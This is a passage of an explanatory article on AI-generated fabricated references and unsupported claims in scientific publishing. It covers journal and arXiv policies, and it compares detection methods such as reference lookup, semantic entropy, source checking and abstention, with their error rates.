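Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which added a section on AI in January (ICMJE, 2026). Under *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should require authors to disclose whether they used AI to produce their work. Authors who did should explain how in both the cover letter and the paper. They may not list a chatbot as an author or cite AI-generated material as a primary source. They remain responsible for everything a model writes for them and for fully citing quoted material. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* also tells reviewers and editors not to upload manuscripts to AI systems that may not keep them confidential, unless the authors have explicitly agreed.

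These rules make clear who is to blame for an invented reference, but they mention a consequence only for failing to disclose the use of AI, which journals may treat as misconduct in some circumstances. An author can fully disclose AI use and still submit references that do not exist. RheumNow notes that some authors do not disclose it because they fear biased reviews or do not know the rules. It also describes a stricter journal policy that restricts the use of AI for references.

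Publishers generally bar AI tools from authorship and hold the human authors responsible, according to the University of Texas Libraries. Their responses to invented references vary more. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns a manuscript to its authors if it contains suspect references, and usually rejects it if more than a small proportion of the references are suspect or if they affect the integrity of the work. PLOS said it was exploring ways to screen references across all its journals. It does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent and is for the author's institution to judge.

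Opinions differ on what to do about hallucinated references in published papers. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue in a commentary on the *Lancet* audit that journals should retract any paper that contains one, which might make authors check more carefully. David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health replies that retraction should depend on how much the reference supports the results. Topaz agrees, and would retract the paper with 18 fabricated references but correct a paper with a single, incidental fabricated reference.

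For clinical trials, Resnik's test seems fairer than retracting every affected paper. Retracting them all would be simple and probably a good deterrent, but it would also withdraw sound trials because of a careless sentence in the introduction. The test protects review articles less, because their conclusions rest on the papers they cite.

Publishers have taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the papers, which suggests that few authors have faced serious consequences so far. In one exception, *Hong Kong Free Press* reported in December 2025 that a professor at the University of Hong Kong had resigned as associate dean after a scandal over AI-generated references.

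### What arXiv requires

The preprint server arXiv has set a more definite penalty than most journals. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. According to 404 Media, his examples included hallucinated references and a chatbot's remarks to the user that the author had left in. The reasoning was that after such a lapse "we can't trust anything in the paper".

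CERN Courier (2026) describes how the ban works. Software looks for suspect papers, and readers can report others after publication. All co-authors who agreed to be listed normally share responsibility. For a physics collaboration with thousands of members, arXiv lets the collaboration find and punish the person who submitted the paper, but may also suspend that person. After the year, an author can ask to return. Some must then submit only work that has passed peer review at a reputable journal or conference, typically for their first three submissions.

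That condition relies on the same peer review that left 85 per cent of invented references in place as preprints moved from bioRxiv to journals. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale. Zhao and colleagues' data end nine months before the announcement, so they can't show whether the ban has worked.

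The number of submissions makes enforcement harder. Gault (2026) reports that submissions had doubled in two years and that moderators were struggling to keep up. On 1 October 2026, arXiv therefore limited every author to two submissions a month. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, because moderators have to spend time on them too (闻乐, 2026). The site received 40,363 submissions in September and, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), about 42,000 new papers in October, the first month of the limit. One month is too short to judge the limit, but it does not stop the number of authors from growing.

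## How false claims can be caught before publication

An archive that receives 40,000 papers a month can't check every reference by hand, but a program can look up each title. This takes little effort and catches most invented papers, but it doesn't show whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it. Checks for false statements either miss a whole class of errors or require a person to read the source.

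### Looking up titles

Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CiteCheck*, describe a program that checks references in scientific reports. With human review added at the end, a lookup of this kind has four steps:

1. Parse the reference. Fixed rules split it into title, authors, year and identifiers such as the DOI, and a language model handles the formats that the rules can't.
2. Query several databases. The program searches Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex in turn, then the web if none of them has a close match.
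3. Compare the reference with the best record. The titles have to be similar enough, allowing for small differences in spelling. A language model then scores the agreement between the two records from 0 to 10. A high score means a correct reference, a middling one a real paper with wrong details, and a low one an invented paper.
4. Review the alarms. A person looks at the references that failed and decides whether the author or the program made the mistake.

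Khajavi and colleagues tested the automatic steps on physics references, about two-thirds of which they had altered or replaced with invented ones. The program chose the correct label out of three 88.9 per cent of the time. The best general-purpose model, given a few worked examples first, scored 83.2 per cent.

Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real can work much worse than CiteCheck. Xu, Qiu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and let the models search the web. Average accuracy was 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56 per cent by rejecting nearly every reference, including 44 of the 50 valid ones. The two tests used different references, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but CiteCheck's design has the advantage that its language model never judges a reference from memory and only compares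 it with a record the program has already found.

### Why most alarms can be false

A program that wrongly flags only one real reference in a thousand can still produce mostly false alarms, because fabricated references are rare. The *Lancet* audit, *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), covered 97.1 million references. At that error rate, it would have produced about 97,000 false alarms against some 4,000 fabricated references, so only one alarm in 25 would have been real. Checking them all at two minutes each would have taken a person more than 3,300 hours.

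Topaz and colleagues used a series of filters to reduce false alarms. One removed references that the software had split up wrongly. Then a small language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, screened out references that differed from the real title only in wording. For example, one paper cited "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", an informal version of a much longer title about people with intellectual disabilities. About 9 per cent of the references on the audit's final list were flagged wrongly, which works out to roughly one false alarm per 270,000 references checked. Such strict filters may well have discarded some fabricated references too.

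The share of flags that are false alarms depends heavily on how common invented references are. The table assumes a program that catches every invented reference and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of real ones.

| References checked | Share invented | Real alarms per 10,000 | False alarms per 10,000 | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The *Lancet* audit's set | 0.004% | 0.4 | 10 | 4% |
| PubMed Central in August 2025, as Zhao and colleagues estimate | 0.27% | 27 | 10 | 73% |
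| Chatbot lists in the brain injury test | 28.3% | 2,830 | 7 | 99.7% |

Lookup is therefore most efficient when an author checks a chatbot's list before using it, and least efficient when somebody searches an archive years later. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is also optimistic. After two rounds of cleaning, Zhao and colleagues still had no match for 1.54 per cent of references, most of which were probably real works. If the false-alarm rate were 1.5 per cent, only about 15 per cent of the alarms in the PubMed Central row would be correct. An author with 50 references would still get less than one false alarm on average and could check it in a few minutes.

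A reviewer can also expect some alarms to be wrong, even in chatbot output. Naser had a model search the web for 75 references that the program had classed as invented under its more lenient limit, and 8 turned out to be real.

A cardiology study from August 2026 suggests that reference lookup now mainly has to catch valid PubMed numbers attached to the wrong articles. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes how three models with web search wrote 270 reviews containing 8,050 references. The share of references with a problem was 11.5 per cent for GPT-5.5, 29.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 77 per cent of the errors, the PubMed number was valid but belonged to a different article, and only 0.6 per cent were pure fabrications.

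The researchers then tried an automated check on 270 references that experts had judged. It caught 60 of the 62 faulty ones and wrongly flagged about 3 of the 208 good ones. That is excellent for an author or a journal, but the same false-alarm rate over 97.1 million references would produce about 1.4 million false alarms. A program can detect a mismatched number by comparing two records, but someone or something has to read the right paper to find out whether it supports the claim. Yesil Science confuses these two problems when it presents the mismatched numbers as real papers cited for claims they do not contain.

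### Asking the same question several times

Often there is no reference to look up, for instance when a chatbot simply states a dose. A user can then ask again and see whether the answer changes. Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called semantic entropy. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implied the other. A language model made that judgement. They then calculated the entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

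SE = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. This is the simpler of two versions. The other weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, and it performs about equally well.

Suppose a model answers ten times how much of a drug an adult should take each day. Six answers recommend 5 mg, in wordings such as "5 mg once daily" and "one 5 mg tablet a day". Three recommend 10 mg and one recommends 20 mg. The entropy is

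−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

If all ten answers recommended the same dose, the entropy would be 0, and if each recommended a different dose, it would be ln 10, or 2.30. Grouping the answers by meaning matters because ten answers that all recommend 5 mg may be worded in ten different ways, and a measure that compared only the words would give 2.30 for those too.

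A model that never learned the dose spreads its probability over several plausible ones, so repeated samples give different answers and the entropy rises. But if the training text repeated a wrong dose, such as 50 mg, the model may put nearly all its probability on that dose. Ten out of ten samples then give 50 mg, and the entropy is 0, as it would be for a well-known correct dose. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and present the method as a test for arbitrary errors only.

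In experiments that included life-science questions, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the best rival method and 50 per cent for chance. The method sometimes grouped answers incorrectly. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different and reported uncertainty, although the year was correct.

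For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had a model split biographies into single facts and write questions that each fact would answer. They then sampled new answers to those questions. A similar procedure could work for a trial summary, but it multiplies the number of calls to the model.

### Errors that repeat

The usefulness of semantic entropy now depends on how many errors still vary when a model answers the same question again. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. When errors varied, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 82 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the questions. The figure fell to 36 to 54 per cent for self-consistent errors, which is no better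 than chance.

Entropy checks miss errors that a model repeats consistently, almost by definition, because answers that all agree have an entropy of zero. A more worrying finding is that in larger versions of the Qwen and Llama models, errors that varied between answers became much rarer, while consistently repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. As models improve, a growing share of the remaining errors may therefore be ones that repeating the question can't expose.

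A second model can help catch false claims. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which one Qwen model made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained a small program to detect signs of error in the internal activity of both models, and it did clearly better than a program that examined only one. The method needs access to the models' internals, which companies such as OpenAI don't give to users.

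In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on seven sets of questions, mostly about finance and general knowledge. For 39 to 99 per cent of the questions a model got wrong, all its answers fell into one group. The original form of semantic entropy scored between 48 and 62 per cent for GPT-5.4, close to guessing.

Part of this may come from how the researchers grouped the answers. They converted each answer into a list of numbers and grouped answers with similar lists, instead of checking whether the answers implied each other. Two long summaries that differ in a single figure would probably count as similar, which could easily happen with the financial summaries that produced the 99 per cent. A medical system that grouped "5 mg" with "50 mg" would have the same weakness.

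Several later methods try to detect false claims even when a model's sampled answers agree. Pawar and colleagues combined the agreement between answers with the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens, since a model can write the same wrong answer every time without assigning it a high probability. The combined method was the best in nearly half of their comparisons, but no method was best in all of them. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also rewords the question before sampling, which could expose errors that depend on the wording. This method beat strong alternatives on two sets of general questions. Neither change would help much with a falsehood that the model has learned firmly.

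### A test in radiology

In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 706 questions about medical images. They sampled 15 answers to each question and withheld the model's answer if the entropy was above a limit equivalent to 0.69 on the scale used above. They would have withheld the answer in the dose example, where the entropy was 0.90.

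The filter raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 51.7 to 76.3 per cent, but the model then answered only 334 questions. These figures imply that the filter withheld about 262 wrong answers and 110 right ones, and let about 79 wrong answers through. One of them described an image as an MRI scan without contrast, and all 15 samples agreed on it.

The newer GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate before filtering but gained less from it, rising from 54.8 per cent to 63.8 per cent on the 499 questions it still answered. Its answers varied less, so more of its errors passed the filter. Results were also poor on questions about what was abnormal in an image, where help was most needed. GPT-4o answered 13.6 per cent of these 125 questions correctly. The filter let through 11 of its answers, and only 4 of them were right.

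### Reading the cited paper

Checking a claim against its source can catch errors that a model makes repeatedly, because the check doesn't rely on the model's own answers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which 50 to 90 per cent of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. Even when GPT-4o searched the web, about 30 per cent of its individual statements lacked support.

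*OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked whether real papers cited by AI agents in answers to unsolved biomedical questions supported the agents' claims. According to one judging model, 41 per cent of DeepSeek-V4's citations supported the claim, 46 per cent supported part of it and 13 per cent did not support it. A second judging model put the unsupported share at 7.6 per cent, so the result depends on which model does the checking. Both models read only titles and abstracts and could have missed support in the full text.

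Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, tested how well models detect citation errors. They collected 1,453 pairs of a citing sentence and a passage from the cited paper. About a third of the sentences were correct, and each of the rest had one of nine types of error, such as a changed number, a reversed finding or a claim broader than the evidence. Eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had to name the type of error or mark the sentence correct.

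The hardest errors for every model were those that required understanding the meaning, such as turning a finding about Twitter into one about all social media. These resemble the overgeneralisations that Peters and Chin-Yee found in medical summaries. Letting the models reason before answering raised their average score for naming the error by 13 points out of 100, but by only 1.4 points when the researchers asked only for correct or incorrect. An editor deciding whether to open a paper needs only that simpler judgement.

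Real checking is harder than this test in one respect, because the models received the relevant passage and did not have to find it in a long article. Researchers also created the errors deliberately, mostly using papers about language technology, so the mix of errors may differ from that in medical manuscripts. Two researchers who classified the same errors independently had substantial but far from complete agreement.

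Tests in other fields also give reasons for caution. In law, *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) concludes that it is still difficult to judge whether a source supports a claim, even when the checker knows which source to read. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* compared six models with radiologists. The models agreed rather poorly with the radiologists about hallucinations, missing some and reporting others that weren't there.

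A program can help by splitting an answer into single facts and tracing each to a document. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* reports that this improved medical answers, especially those of smaller models, which a hospital might run on its own computers. In a related randomised trial, clinicians trusted recommendations more when they could see each claim linked to a guideline. But greater trust helps only if the links are right. The dermatology physicians in the earlier experiment often gave up correct answers when a source seemed to support the model.

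### Atomic sentences

People can divide a text in the same way. *Teaching the Atomic Sentence Method for Source-Verified, AI-Assisted Literature Synthesis* (Liu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-day workshop for 18 health professionals in Taiwan. Participants broke papers into statements of at most 25 words, each understandable on its own. Each statement had a label giving the author, year, page and role, such as "finding" or "limitation".

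For the diabetes trial described earlier, an atomic sentence might read, "In young people with type 2 diabetes, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks." It specifies the patients, the comparison and the duration, all of which a chatbot's summary might omit.

The participants uploaded their papers to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions based on documents the user supplies, and used it to draft sentences. They then checked each sentence against the original PDF and discarded any that it didn't support instead of correcting them. They could use other chatbots to find papers or polish prose, but not to add citations.

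The method addresses both invented sources and unsupported claims, and it leaves the final decision to someone who has looked at the paper. However, it is slow. At three minutes per atomic sentence, a review with 100 of them would take five hours to check. The method can also miss omissions. For example, every sentence in a text about high cholesterol can be accurate while none mentions the inherited form that needs urgent treatment.

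All 18 participants finished the workshop and said they would recommend it. This shows busy clinicians will accept the method, but the researchers did not measure whether it reduces errors. They didn't even record how many sentences participants discarded, which would have given a first idea of how often the tool's drafts failed.

### What abstention costs in correct answers

A developer can also try to prevent false claims by making the model abstain more often. The simplest way is to state in the prompt how sure the model should be before it answers, as an open rubric does. Terven and colleagues compared such a prompt with two kinds of training on TriviaQA. Their published rates give the following results per 100 questions, averaged over thresholds of 65 and 85 per cent.

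| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt stating the threshold | 45.3 | 34.1 | 20.6 |
| Model trained to abstain, best version | 21.5 | 6.1 | 72.4 |
| Separate model trained to judge answers | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 |

Compared with the prompt alone, the separate judge removed 29.6 wrong answers but also 18.9 right ones. This trade is worthwhile if an error does more than about two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. An error in a drug dose clearly does, but for a list of papers that an author will look up anyway, losing two-fifths of the right answers could be worse than leaving the errors in.

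On NQ-Open, the second set of general questions, the judge removed more wrong answers for each right one lost than on the first set, but the answers it released were much less reliable. Wrong answers fell from 42.3 to 4.1 per 100 and right ones from 14.8 to 5.4, so more than 40% of the released answers were still wrong. The true error rates are probably somewhat lower on both sets, because the automatic grading required an exact match with a reference answer. In a review of 150 responses, 40 that the grading program had marked wrong were correct in meaning.

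Abstention also does little to prevent falsehoods a model has learned, such as bixonimania. Warning the model that the user's information may be wrong addresses false premises more directly, and it reduced failures by about a third in the test with invented medical terms.

The table compares the checks across the four forms of false claim. The last column gives rough estimates of the time people need for each check, because few of the studies measured it.

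| Check | Fabricated reference | Invented fact | Elaborated false premise | Distorted summary | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title lookup | Catches most; misses those that an index already lists | Misses | Misses | Misses | Minutes per alarm |
| Repeated sampling | Catches those that vary | Catches those that vary; misses learned falsehoods | Misses if every answer accepts the premise | Catches only if the summaries disagree | Little, apart from finding the withheld answers elsewhere |
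| Checking claims against sources | Catches, since there is no paper to open | Catches unless the source is also false | Catches if someone checks the premise too | Catches most; misses omissions | Minutes per claim, hours per paper |
| Abstention prompts and training | Prevents some | Prevents some; misses confident errors | Prevents some, mainly with a specific warning | Little effect | Little, apart from finding the withheld answers elsewhere |
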